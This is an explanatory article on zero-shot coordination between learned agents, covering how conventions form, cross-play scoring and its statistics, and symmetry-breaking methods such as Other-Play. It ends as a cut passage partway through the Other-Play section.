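# Zero-shot coordination between learned agents, and whether an external observer can read actors it has never seen

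## Learned conventions, new partners and outside observers

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building artificial agents that can work, from the first meeting, with a partner they have never trained with. ("Zero-shot" is a machine-learning term for a test without practice examples.) The problem arises because agents that train together tend to develop habits particular to them and to rely on each other's. Two agents may therefore perform perfectly together, but fail when either is paired with an equally competent new partner.

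*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the problem under this name. One of its motivating cases was traffic, where self-driving cars from several firms meet every day in situations they have not rehearsed. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) adds the newer case of coding software in which agents built on different companies' language models write one program together.

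A related problem is whether an observer that takes no part in the work can interpret agents it has never watched. The observer first watches other agents and learns what they mean by their messages or movements.

### How a convention forms

Two robots approach each other head-on in a corridor. Each can swerve to its own left or right. They pass if both go left or both go right. If one goes left and the other goes right, they end up on the same side of the corridor and collide. The designer gives both robots a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for a collision, but doesn't specify which side to take.

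Suppose one robot goes right with probability q. Its partner then gets an average reward of q for going right and 1 − q for going left. These are equal at q = 1/2, but noise in early training moves q away from that value. If q drifts to 0.51, going right has a slightly higher average reward, so the partner goes right more often, which raises the first robot's average reward for going right. This continues until both always go right. If q had first drifted below 1/2 instead, both would have ended up always going left, and they would also coordinate every time.

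*Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Everett and colleagues, 2017) describes passing conventions that emerged in simulated vehicles whose training rewarded only quick, collision-free travel. Two identical vehicles swapping places passed each other on the right, while two vehicles of different sizes and speeds passed on the left. Which convention emerged depended largely on the neural network's initial values and the random cases in its training. The team could produce either right-handed or left-handed rules from the same starting network by adding a small penalty for meeting others on the wrong side.

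Coordination can fail when robots from different training runs meet. In the swerving-robot example from *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), half of these meetings end in a crash if each run settles on left or right at random. Even if 80% of runs settle on the right, two independent runs agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so nearly a third of the pairings still crash.

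A habit of this kind is a convention, which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate and works only if both sides use it. The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known analysis in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) describes his account of a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. It perpetuates itself because nobody gains by deviating alone, and it is arbitrary because some other regularity would have worked if everyone had followed it.

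Lewis also required common knowledge: the participants know these facts, know that the others know them, and so on. Trained robots need not know any of this, so Tyler Burge's view fits them better than Lewis's. Burge argued that an isolated people who believe theirs is the only possible language still speak by convention, because arbitrariness depends on the situation and not on what anyone believes. Other critics hold that arbitrariness comes in degrees, depending on how likely a solution is to emerge. That fits the lopsided case above, where the right-hand habit is less arbitrary than a coin toss but a stranger can still have the other habit.

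Coordination sometimes requires agents to act differently. Hayler and colleagues based a game called Narrow Tunnel on a video of two Waymo driverless cars at a narrow passage, each trying to yield to the other. Yielding works well with assertive human drivers, but it produces a deadlock when both cars do it. The convention here has to assign one car to lead and the other to wait, and again either assignment would do.

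### The cooperative task

Researchers model such situations as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) defined the model in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* for problems such as two robots pushing a box together. Communicating takes time that the robots could spend pushing, so for long stretches each must act using only its own sensors.

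At every step the world is in some state. Each agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of that state, and picks an action. The state and the actions together determine how likely each next state is, and they also determine a single reward that all the agents share. A policy is an agent's rule for acting: it takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and returns an action, or a probability for each action. The policies of both agents make up a joint policy, and its quality is the expected return J:

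$$J(\pi^1,\pi^2)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a^1_t,a^2_t)\right]$$

Here π¹ and π² are the two policies, and R is the shared reward at step t, when the world is in state s and the agents take actions a¹ and a². The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The expectation 𝔼 averages over all random outcomes.

Because the agents share a reward, neither can gain at the other's expense. When two competent agents fail together, the cause is that their policies are incompatible. In the corridor, J(right, right) and J(left, left) both equal 1, while J(right, left) equals 0. Two joint policies are therefore optimal, and an algorithm that maximises J succeeds if it finds either one.

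Finding the best joint policy is also hard. Bernstein and colleagues proved that no algorithm can solve every such problem with two or more agents in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. For large tasks, researchers therefore usually train neural networks by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) and accept whatever good joint policy the search finds.

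### Seeds, self-play and symmetry

Where the search ends depends partly on the random seed, which fixes the network's initial values and the chance events during training. Running the same code with two seeds gives two independently trained agents. According to Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, several teams would ideally each write the algorithm from scratch and then test their agents together, but that costs too much, so researchers use seeds as a substitute for independent developers. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) calls habits that differ from run to run "seed-specific conventions" and treats them as something to test for in a trained system, not as a certainty.

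The standard training method is self-play, in which agents learn with the same partners they will have in the test. Often a single learner controls both sides. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. In two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, habits specific to one training run do no harm. Treutlein and colleagues note that optimal strategies in these games are interchangeable, so an optimal strategy from one run holds up against an optimal opponent from any other. In cooperative tasks, optimal strategies from different runs may not work well together.

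*Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that a single person can form conventions too, as arbitrary patterns that coordinate past and future selves. Someone who always leaves their keys in the same drawer knows where to find them, but the habit doesn't help a visitor who is looking for them.

Many of these incompatible solutions come from symmetry. A symmetry is a relabelling of a task's states, actions and observations that leaves its dynamics and rewards unchanged. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot on a square grid with the goal in the middle. Turning the grid upside down and swapping the actions "up" and "down" leaves the problem unchanged. In the corridor, the relabelling swaps left and right.

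If a joint policy earns the maximum, any version of it that is relabelled throughout does too. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) add in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* that a learning process that produces one of these policies is equally likely to produce each of its relabelled versions in another run. A pair of agents "breaks" the symmetry when it settles on one version. If both robots could turn faster to the right than to the left, there would be no symmetry to break, because passing on the right would earn more, and two robots that had never met could each learn this separately.

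### The referential game

The same thing happens when agents have to communicate. A common test bed for learned communication is the referential game, a variation on a signalling game from Lewis's 1969 book. The game has two players, an actor and a receiver, and one round runs as follows.

1. The environment draws an intent, the item to convey, from a known list.
2. The actor sees the intent and emits a message, which may be a symbol or a movement.
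3. The receiver sees the message but not the intent, and guesses which intent it stands for.
4. Both players receive the same reward, for instance 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one.

This is a small Dec-POMDP. The intent is the part of the state that only the actor observes, the message is the actor's action, and the guess is the receiver's action.

In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016), two networks, an actor and a receiver, saw a pair of photographs. The actor chose one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100 to convey its intent, which was one of the photographs, and the receiver pointed at a picture. The symbols had no meaning at first. The networks shared no internal values, and their only feedback was whether the receiver had pointed at the right picture, so any meaning the symbols acquired came from those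 two networks' history together. Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, replaced the symbol with the motion of a simulated robot arm.

Many papers call the actor the "sender" and the receiver the "listener". Bullard and colleagues also call the receiver an "observer", but unlike an external observer, it trains with the actor and shares its reward.

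### Cheap talk and costly signals

A message is cheap talk if sending it carries no penalty and it affects the task only through how the receiver interprets it. Agents in such a game may not develop a useful language. Lazaridou and colleagues point out, drawing on game theory, that play can settle into precise signalling, vague signalling, or messages that carry no information.

A pair that reaches a precise code has found one of many possible codes. With ten intents and ten symbols, there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to give every intent its own symbol, and all of them earn full reward. If the actor and receiver both swap the same two symbols, they still communicate perfectly, but a receiver that has not made the swap will misread both intents. If each training run results in one of these codes at random, a receiver from a different run decodes one message in ten correctly on average, the same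 as blind guessing.

The difficulty remains even when the words are familiar. Hayler and colleagues had language models play a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light to tell the other which it is. In one recorded episode, Gemini 3 Pro, the signaller, took "light on" to mean the cat, while GPT-5.2, the guesser, took it to mean the dog and called that the natural convention.

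A costly signal reduces the shared reward. Bullard and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that conveys an intent by moving to a cell on a grid, while a camera records only its final position. Each step uses energy, so moving to a distant cell uses more than moving to a near one. The environment determines how much energy a move uses, and the amount is the same for every robot, whoever trained it. This gives robots that have never met a common point of reference, which pure cheap talk lacks.

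A signal is costly if sending it lowers the reward and cheap talk if it doesn't, whether the signal is a symbol or a movement. For example, a wave of the arm is cheap talk if the task doesn't penalize effort.

### Two questions about an unfamiliar agent

After an actor has finished training, a new partner may try to act well with it, and a third party may try to decode it only by watching. The table compares both roles with the receiver that trained alongside the actor.

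| | Receiver | New partner | External observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with | This actor, for a shared reward | A different actor, in a separate run | No one; it learned by watching other, finished actors |
| Influence on this actor's code | Helped to shape it | None | None |
| Sees in the test | Its own observations, including the actor's message | Its own observations, including the actor's message | The actor's messages or movements |
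| Has to | Act | Act | Name the intent |
| Score | The task's return, in self-play | The task's return, with this actor | Share of intents decoded correctly |

Zero-shot coordination is about how well an agent works with a new partner. It is usually measured by cross-play, the return that agents from separate runs get when they act together. Bullard and colleagues tested the external observer differently in the 2020 paper. They froze the trained actors, split them into two groups, trained the observer on one group and tested it on the other. The actors in the second group are unseen actors because the observer's training data included none of their behaviour.

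In the simplest referential game, acting means guessing the intent. If a correct guess earns 1 and a wrong guess earns 0, the two scores, average return and the share of correct guesses, are equal. A new partner and an external observer may still differ in experience. The partner may have known only the actor it trained with, while the observer may have watched many actors and so had a chance to learn which features of behaviour stay the same across them.

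In other tasks, an agent can have one of the two abilities without the other. A robot in the corridor may be able to slow down until the stranger has gone by. That works whichever way the stranger swerves, so the robot can earn a fair return without predicting the stranger's movements. An observer behind a window might predict every swerve correctly, but its score would not measure whether it could get out of the way in time.

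Decoding accuracy also needs to be compared with the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent intent. If an actor has to convey "yes" in 60% of rounds, an observer that ignores the actor and always answers "yes" scores 60%. Only a score above this baseline is evidence that the observer has read anything in the actor's behaviour.

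## How zero-shot coordination is defined and scored

Whether two agents count as strangers depends on what their designers may agree on in advance. Designers who can exchange finished programs have no coordination problem, but they may be unable to coordinate their agents if they can't share even a method. Definitions of zero-shot coordination fall between these extremes, and since 2020 researchers have changed more than once how much prior agreement they allow.

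### What the designers may agree on

In Hu and colleagues' version of zero-shot coordination, several designers know that their agents will have to work together but don't yet know on which task. They can agree on one learning algorithm. Each designer then runs it separately, trains agents for every role in the task and keeps one. The chosen agents meet once, with no record of each other's earlier behaviour and no time to retrain, although an agent may still react to what its partner does during the meeting.

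The designers can't agree on labels for the task's states, actions and observations. If they could, they might write "in a corridor, go right" into the algorithm, and every robot would follow it. People often rely on outside knowledge of this kind. Hu and colleagues mention a puzzle in which two friends lose each other in New York and must guess where to meet. A famous landmark is a good guess because both friends know it is famous, not because meeting there is worth more. Without labels, an algorithm can use only differences within the task itself, such as one action earning more than another.

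Treutlein and colleagues turned this informal description into a mathematical one, the label-free coordination game. For two designers, the value of an algorithm σ is

$$U(\sigma)=\mathbb{E}\left[J\left(f_1(\pi_1)^1,\;f_2(\pi_2)^2\right)\right]$$

Designer 1 gets a randomly relabelled copy of the task and uses σ to train a joint policy π₁ on it. Designer 2 does the same with another copy and gets π₂. The functions f₁ and f₂ translate the policies back to the original labels. The superscripts mark which agent is taken from each policy, and J is the expected return, as before.

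Treutlein and colleagues, who formalized the definition, also found a loophole in it. Some tasks have several equally good solutions that are incompatible with one another even without labels. The designers can then all use the same arbitrary scoring function and choose the solution it ranks highest. The team proved that a method of this kind is optimal in the label-free game. In their experiments, the scoring function was a neural network with random weights generated from a fixed seed. Designers who share such a function have agreed on a convention in advance, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to rule out.

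They therefore proposed a stricter version, in which the designers may share high-level ideas for an algorithm, but not random seeds, parameters or code, and each has to write the program independently. Its weakness is that nobody has drawn a sharp line between an idea and an implementation detail. "Prefer the simpler solution" sounds like an idea, but two programmers may measure simplicity differently, and a formula for measuring it starts to look like shared code. Treutlein and colleagues left the stricter version informal for this reason. Later papers have adopted parts of it. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes designers who agree on a learning rule and implement it independently, without agreeing on seeds.

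Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, add a looser variant of zero-shot coordination in which both sides receive the same written conventions but still prepare separately. Their reason is that people often settle conventions without practising together. For example, strangers in a casual soccer match may agree who will play in goal, and players of the card game Hanabi may agree beforehand how to interpret hints.

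In Chirra and colleagues' experiments, a language model writes a policy as a computer program, tests it and revises it. Each run starts in a fresh session with a differently worded prompt and no access to the other runs. But all runs of one model share what the model learned before the experiment, so they are less independent than two neural networks that start from random values. The researchers acknowledge that this shared knowledge may help, but argue that people coordinating with strangers also draw on a common understanding of what actions mean.

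### The lever game and ad hoc teamwork

Hu and colleagues illustrate their definition with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without seeing the other's choice, and they earn a reward only if they pull the same one. If the reward is 1 for every lever, strangers can only guess, and their expected reward is 1/10. In a variant of the game, the reward is 0.9 for one lever and still 1 for the other nine.

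Two agents that train together settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1.0 in self-play, since the odd lever would earn them only 0.9. But the nine levers differ only in their labels, so separate training runs choose among them at random. Agents from two different runs match with probability 1/9, and their expected reward is about 0.11. The odd lever is the best choice for agents that trained separately, because it is the only one both can identify without labels. Two agents that always pull it earn 0.9, whether or not they trained together.

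This answer assumes that the partner's designer is also trying to solve the zero-shot problem. An older research problem, ad hoc teamwork, doesn't assume that. There an agent has to join a team that already exists, like a robot substituted into a soccer side, and the aim is to play as well as possible with whatever teammates it finds. Researchers often let the agent learn about its teammates during play. Leaving that difference aside, the two objectives are

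$$\text{ad hoc teamwork:}\;\;\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho\sim P}\left[J(\pi,\rho)\right]\qquad\qquad\text{zero-shot coordination:}\;\;\max_{\sigma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\rho\sim\sigma}\left[J(\pi,\rho)\right]$$

In ad hoc teamwork, the partner ρ comes from a fixed population P, and the designer looks for the best response π to it. In zero-shot coordination, both agents come from the same algorithm σ, so changing the algorithm also changes the partner.

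The two objectives give different answers in the lever game. Suppose the population consists of self-play agents, each of which always pulls one of the nine better levers. An agent paired with them earns 1/9 on average by pulling any of those nine, but nothing by pulling the odd lever, because no agent in the population pulls it. The best response is therefore to pull one of the nine, as Treutlein and colleagues note, and the zero-shot solution of pulling the odd lever is the worst possible choice.

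In a mixed population, the best lever depends on the proportions. If a share p of the partners pull the odd lever and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, the odd lever earns 0.9p on average and any other lever earns (1 − p)/9. These are equal at p = 1/9.1, or about 11%. Above that share, the odd lever is the better choice even for an agent whose only goal is to score well with this population.

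### The cross-play matrix

To measure cross-play, researchers usually run one algorithm with several seeds and pair the resulting agents. Let πᵢ be the joint policy from run i, πᵢ¹ its agent for the first role and πᵢ² its agent for the second. The cross-play score of two joint policies averages both ways of mixing them:

$$\text{XP}(\pi_i,\pi_j)=\frac{J(\pi_i^1,\pi_j^2)}{2}+\frac{J(\pi_j^1,\pi_i^2)}{2}$$

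Both terms matter when the roles differ. In a card game, for instance, an agent from run i may do well if it moves first and badly if the agent from run j moves first.

With S runs, the cross-play matrix has S rows and S columns. The entry in row i and column j is J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²), the return when run i supplies the first agent and run j the second. Each cell on the diagonal pairs two agents from the same run, so the mean of the diagonal is the self-play score. The other cells pair agents from different runs, and their mean is the cross-play score:

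$$\overline{\text{SP}}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}J(\pi_i^1,\pi_i^2)\qquad\qquad\overline{\text{XP}}=\frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}J(\pi_i^1,\pi_j^2)$$

The difference between these means, SP − XP, is the self-play–cross-play gap. For example, four self-play runs of the lever game might settle on levers 2, 5, 5 and 7.

| First agent ↓ / second agent → | Run A (lever 2) | Run B (lever 5) | Run C (lever 5) | Run D (lever 7) |
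|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A (lever 2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run B (lever 5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Run C (lever 5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Run D (lever 7) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal mean is 1. Two of the twelve remaining cells contain a 1, so the cross-play mean is 2/12, or about 0.17, and the gap between the two means is about 0.83. With many more runs, the cross-play mean would approach 1/9.

Hu and colleagues published matrices of this kind for Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and share information through a limited supply of hints. They trained twelve agents with each method, using four network designs and three seeds per design, and every pair played 10,000 games. Agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a strong self-play method, averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their own partners and 2.52 with the others. In one mismatch,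 an agent hinted at the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

Hu and colleagues proposed cross-play between seeds as an easy first check. If two runs of the same program can't work together, an agent probably can't work with a person or with an agent from a different program either. A good score is therefore necessary for zero-shot coordination but, as Chirra and colleagues stress, not sufficient. Cross-play between seeds remains the field's main measure.

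### What a small gap can hide

A small gap means that agents do about as well with strangers as with their own partners, but they may do badly with both. Two agents that ignore the task and earn nothing have a gap of zero, and so do two agents that act completely at random.

Self-play and cross-play scores can match because agents have learned nothing useful. Chirra and colleagues report scores in Yokai, a cooperative memory game in which players look at face-down cards and try to group them by colour. Their agents trained with Other-Play, a method that makes an agent practise with randomly relabelled versions of its partner. In a nine-card game with perfect memory, these agents scored 6.6 in self-play and 4.8 in cross-play, a gap of 1.8. With imperfect memory, the gap disappeared because they failed to learn and scored 0.0 in both. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant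 Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for agents rewarded for acting less predictably. In Yokai, this reward closed the gap only when it was set so high that the agents could no longer learn effectively.

Two methods can also have similar gaps but very different scores. Overcooked is a simulated kitchen in which agents prepare and deliver meals together. On one layout of its second version, a method that trains agents with varied partners scored 64 in self-play and 46 in cross-play. Programs written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 149 and 129. The gaps are 18 and 20, but the programs scored almost three times as much in cross-play. The cross-play score must therefore be the main result, and the gap can help explain why it is low.

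Sometimes the gap is small because the task is easy. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Dizdarević and colleagues, 2025) found that on two layouts of the original game, Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, ordinary self-play agents already worked well with partners they hadn't trained with, so a new method can't show much improvement there. On the other layouts, self-play agents had a significant gap.

*OvercookedV2* also shows how an average can mislead. On a layout called Forced Coordination, self-play agents did well with their own partners, but some pairs that had not trained together failed entirely. The lever game is an extreme case because every cell of its matrix is 0 or 1, so no pair scores the average of 0.11. A designer who wants to know how often new pairs will fail needs the whole matrix of scores.

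Some papers, including *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), report the gap between self-play and cross-play scores as an absolute value, |SP − XP|. This drops the sign, which occasionally matters. In the imperfect-memory version of Yokai, programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 6.3 in self-play and 6.5 in cross-play. The difference is well within the margin of error, but as an absolute value it would look like a small loss from playing with unfamiliar partners.

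### How certain a cross-play score is

A cross-play score usually comes from a handful of training runs, so it needs an error estimate. The common method treats every off-diagonal cell of the matrix as a separate measurement, so eight runs give 8 × 7 = 56 measurements. But cells that share a run tend to be high or low together.

In the corridor example, 80% of training runs settle on the right, so two runs agree with probability 0.68. If run A agrees with run B, A is more likely to belong to the right-hand majority, and the probability that A also agrees with run C rises to (0.8³ + 0.2³)/0.68, or about 0.76. Similarly, a run with an unusual habit lowers the scores across its row and column.

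Forkel and colleagues point out that the mean of all these cells is still correct on average, but the usual formula for its standard error is wrong. For the corridor with eight runs, the formula gives about 0.06. Repeating the whole experiment many times, with eight new runs each time, would produce mean cross-play scores with a standard deviation of about 0.18.

Their alternative is to use every run only once. For a two-player task, they train 2m runs and divide them into m separate pairs. If xⱼ is the cross-play score of pair j, the estimates are

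$$\hat{\mu}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}x_j\qquad\qquad\hat{\sigma}^2=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(x_j-\hat{\mu})^2\qquad\qquad\text{standard error}=\frac{\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{m}}$$

No two pairs share a run, so the ordinary formula for independent measurements applies. This loses information, because eight runs now provide only four measurements. In the corridor, the standard error is typically about 0.23.

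Only more training runs, not more games, can show how much the outcome depends on the seed. Forkel and colleagues could simulate 5,000 games of Hanabi in about a quarter of a second, which is enough to make the luck of the cards negligible, but one training run took more than 40 hours for two players and more than 100 hours for five. Because training took so long, and to match earlier papers, they themselves used the usual formula in their main Hanabi comparison, which had four or five runs per method.

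### Separate implementations

Seeds stand in for independent designers, but two designers who read the same paper would also write different code. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this matters. They call their measure cross-implementation cross-play, or XIXP. For two implementations k and m, each with S seeds, it is the average over all pairs with one agent from each:

$$\text{XIXP}(k,m)=\frac{1}{S^2}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\text{XP}(\pi_{k,i},\,\pi_{m,j}),\qquad k\neq m$$

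They then compared the average of this score over all pairs of implementations with the average cross-play score within single implementations (WIXP). If coding choices caused additional failures, WIXP would be higher than XIXP.

The team trained agents in Yokai using Other-Play with independent PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning in which each agent updates its own policy. They began with three kinds of neural network and two strengths of the reward for unpredictable behaviour. They then varied details that programmers often handle differently, such as a network's initial values, the number of layers, whether to reduce the learning rate over time and whether to limit the size of each update. This produced 22 implementations. They trained each one with eight seeds, for a total of 176 policies, and each run took up to nine hours.

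The team discarded eleven of the 22 implementations because their average self-play scores were below 5. Otherwise, agents that hadn't learned the game well enough could have been mistaken for incompatible ones. The remaining eleven all used networks with a memory of earlier observations.

Among these, the average cross-play score was 4.89 within an implementation (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 across implementations (4.75 to 4.94). The team based the intervals on the method of Forkel and colleagues. Changing the code did no measurable harm beyond that of changing the seed, but the intervals leave room for a difference of a few tenths of a point.

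This is reassuring about the many papers that tested only one implementation, but it doesn't mean that Other-Play solves Yokai, because the comparison is only between two kinds of stranger. Both scores are below 5, the minimum self-play score an implementation needed to stay in the experiment, so these agents still did worse with strangers than with their own partners.

In one implementation, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker agents. Those three appear in 18 of the 28 possible pairs, so they affect nearly two thirds of the cross-play score. Wolski and colleagues present this as a reason to use each seed in only one pair. Pairing seeds randomly in this way gives an error estimate that reflects how few seeds there were, but it doesn't reduce the average influence of the weak seeds, since each pair is still equally likely to contain one.

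The experiment covered one environment, one underlying learning algorithm and one method for zero-shot coordination, and the team says the result may not hold for others. The variation was also milder than it would be under the stricter definition. One team chose all the changes from a list of known options, whereas separate teams might misread the description of an algorithm or fill in a missing step in ways nobody had listed.

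### Partners from other algorithms

A harder test drops the assumption that both designers use the same algorithm. Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, gave the different versions names. Ordinary cross-play between seeds is "intra-algorithm" cross-play. In "inter-algorithm" cross-play, the partners come from all the other algorithms in an experiment. In "one-sided" cross-play, an agent from a method for zero-shot coordination meets partners from methods that were not meant for strangers. All of these scores have the same form:

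$$J(\alpha;B)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\alpha,\;\rho\sim B}\left[J(\pi,\rho)\right]$$

Here α is the algorithm under test, and B is the algorithm or group of algorithms that supplies the partner.

Lucas and Allen collected 128 Hanabi agents from nine algorithms and had every pair play 2,500 games, almost 41 million in total. The table gives the results for two of the algorithms. Off-Belief Learning is a method for zero-shot coordination in which an agent interprets its partner's past moves as if a specified reference policy had made them. SAD+AUX is the self-play method SAD with an added training task, predicting whether a card is playable.

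| Partner in the test | Off-Belief Learning | SAD+AUX |
|---|---|---|
| Own partner (self-play) | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Another run of the same algorithm | 24.2 | 17.7 |
| The eight other algorithms | 5.2 | 13.1 |
| Three self-play algorithms only (one-sided) | 1.0 | 5.9 |

Off-Belief Learning had no gap between self-play and ordinary cross-play, but its agents almost always failed with partners from the self-play algorithms. No method did well on the one-sided test, where the best score was 7.4 out of 25. Across the algorithms, intra-algorithm scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with inter-algorithm scores and −0.08 with one-sided scores. These figures are rough because they come from nine algorithms at most, but they don't support the idea that success with other seeds predicts success with other methods.

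In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast. Off-Belief Learning scored 23.80 in ordinary cross-play and 3.80 in the one-sided test. They conclude that the method lacks genuine zero-shot ability, but this doesn't follow under Hu and colleagues' definition. In the lever game, an agent that always pulls the odd lever succeeds with strangers that use the same algorithm, but it would score zero in a one-sided test against self-play agents. One-sided cross-play is closer to ad hoc teamwork, because its partners come from a fixed population that was not trained to be compatible with new agents.

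The practical objection is still strong, because real designers may never agree on an algorithm. If they don't, they need the ability that the one-sided test measures. The disagreement is therefore about which strangers an agent is likely to meet, which a cross-play score doesn't measure.

These wider scores also depend on which partners are in the group. The one-sided scores of 1.0 and 3.80 for Off-Belief Learning are not comparable, because Lucas and Allen used partners from three self-play algorithms and Hui and colleagues added a fourth, SAD+AUX. Lucas and Allen warn that a researcher could favour a method by filling the group with similar ones. In their own experiment, 74 of the 104 agents taken from earlier work were variants of SAD. Their standard errors, about 0.01 or 0.02, don't reflect the choice of agents. The errors are small because the experiment included millions of games,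 but it had only five trained agents for Off-Belief Learning, for example.

Researchers have responded by choosing different groups of test partners. *State Blocking* reports a "held-out" score with partners from other zero-shot coordination methods, which excludes the self-play agents with which Off-Belief Learning scored so poorly. Chirra and colleagues paired programs written by different language models. In every version of Yokai and *OvercookedV2* they tested, these pairs scored higher than pairs of agents trained from different seeds of the best earlier method. Chirra and colleagues are sceptical of artificial partner groups in general, arguing that a group can be varied and new to the agent without resembling anyone the agent will meet in the real world. They prefer bots that imitate human play.

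### Teams of more than two

With n players, there are more ways to mix the runs. Forkel and colleagues define the cross-play score of n joint policies as the average over all ways of assigning one run to each role:

$$J_{\text{XP}}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J\left(\pi^1_{\phi(1)},\dots,\pi^n_{\phi(n)}\right)\right]$$

Here φ is a random ordering of the runs, so run φ(1) supplies the agent for the first role, and so on. For two players, this formula is the same as the earlier one. In larger teams, no two members have trained together, which makes the test much harder. If all players in the lever game must pull the same lever, self-play agents from different runs succeed with probability 1/9 in a team of two, 1/81 in a team of three and 1/729 in a team of four.

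Hanabi has the same pattern. Forkel and colleagues trained agents with a conventional self-play setting for teams of two to five.

| Players | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 |

Self-play scores hardly changed as teams grew, but cross-play scores fell almost to zero. A researcher who tested only pairs would have found cross-play scores about a third lower than self-play scores and missed the much larger drop in bigger teams.

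Many real teams include both colleagues and strangers. In *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents*, Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues (2025) extended Overcooked to teams of two, three and five and varied how many members were strangers. They compared ordinary self-play with a method that trains several copies of an agent alongside partners from a varied group. With one stranger in a team of two, agents trained with varied partners did better on average. With one stranger in a team of five, self-play agents did better, and they lost this advantage only when at least three of the five were strangers. On a layout where agents could work without getting in each other's way, self-play agents did well with any number of strangers, because the familiar members could do most of the tasks themselves.

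## Training methods that stop agents from breaking symmetries

To stop agents from making arbitrary choices, a designer first has to specify which choices are arbitrary. The formal definition of a symmetry specifies one large class of these choices.

### What a symmetry does to a policy

A symmetry φ swaps labels within a task: it sends each state to a state, each action to an action and each observation to an observation, one to one. It has to leave the task unchanged:

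$$P(\phi(s')\mid\phi(s),\phi(a))=P(s'\mid s,a)\qquad R(\phi(s),\phi(a))=R(s,a)\qquad O(\phi(o)\mid\phi(s),\phi(a))=O(o\mid s,a)$$

Here P is the probability that the joint action a leads from state s to state s′, R is the reward and O is the probability of the observations o. Forkel and colleagues also require the task to be equally likely to start in s and in φ(s). The set of all symmetries, Φ, is a group, which means that applying one symmetry after another gives a symmetry and that every symmetry has an inverse. In Hanabi, Φ contains the 5! = 120 ways to permute the five card colours.

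A symmetry also turns one policy into another. If τ is everything an agent has observed and done so far, the relabelled policy φ(π) satisfies

$$\phi(\pi)\big(\phi(a)\mid\phi(\tau)\big)=\pi(a\mid\tau)$$

φ(π) does in the relabelled situation what π does in the original one. The return stays the same if both agents switch to their relabelled policies, but it may fall sharply if only one does. A policy is symmetry-equivariant if φ(π) = π for every symmetry φ, and otherwise it breaks a symmetry.

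### The cat/dog game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, introduced a small game that shows the effect. Forkel and colleagues use a version with these rules:

1. Alice, the actor, sees a cat or a dog, each with probability 1/2. Bob, the receiver, can't see it.
2. Alice can set a light to "on" or "off" for free. She can also pay 3 to remove a barrier and reveal the animal to Bob, or bail out, which ends the game with a reward of 1.
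3. Bob sees the light, or the animal if Alice revealed it. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Bob can also bail out for 1.

Alice and Bob can earn 10 with the code "on for cat, off for dog" or with the opposite code. One symmetry of the game swaps cat and dog in the state, in what Alice sees, in what Bob sees behind the barrier and in Bob's guesses. The light and the other actions keep their labels. This symmetry turns the first code into the second. If Alice uses one code and Bob the other, Bob guesses wrong every time and they get −10.

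A symmetry-equivariant Alice has to turn the light on equally often for cats and for dogs, so Bob learns nothing from it. Her best option is to reveal the animal, which earns 10 − 3 = 7. Bailing out also preserves the symmetry but earns only 1.

### Other-Play

Self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), the return with a partner whose labels match. Without shared labels, the partner's designer could just as easily have ended up with any relabelled version of π². The Other-Play objective of Hu and colleagues therefore averages over all of them:

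$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

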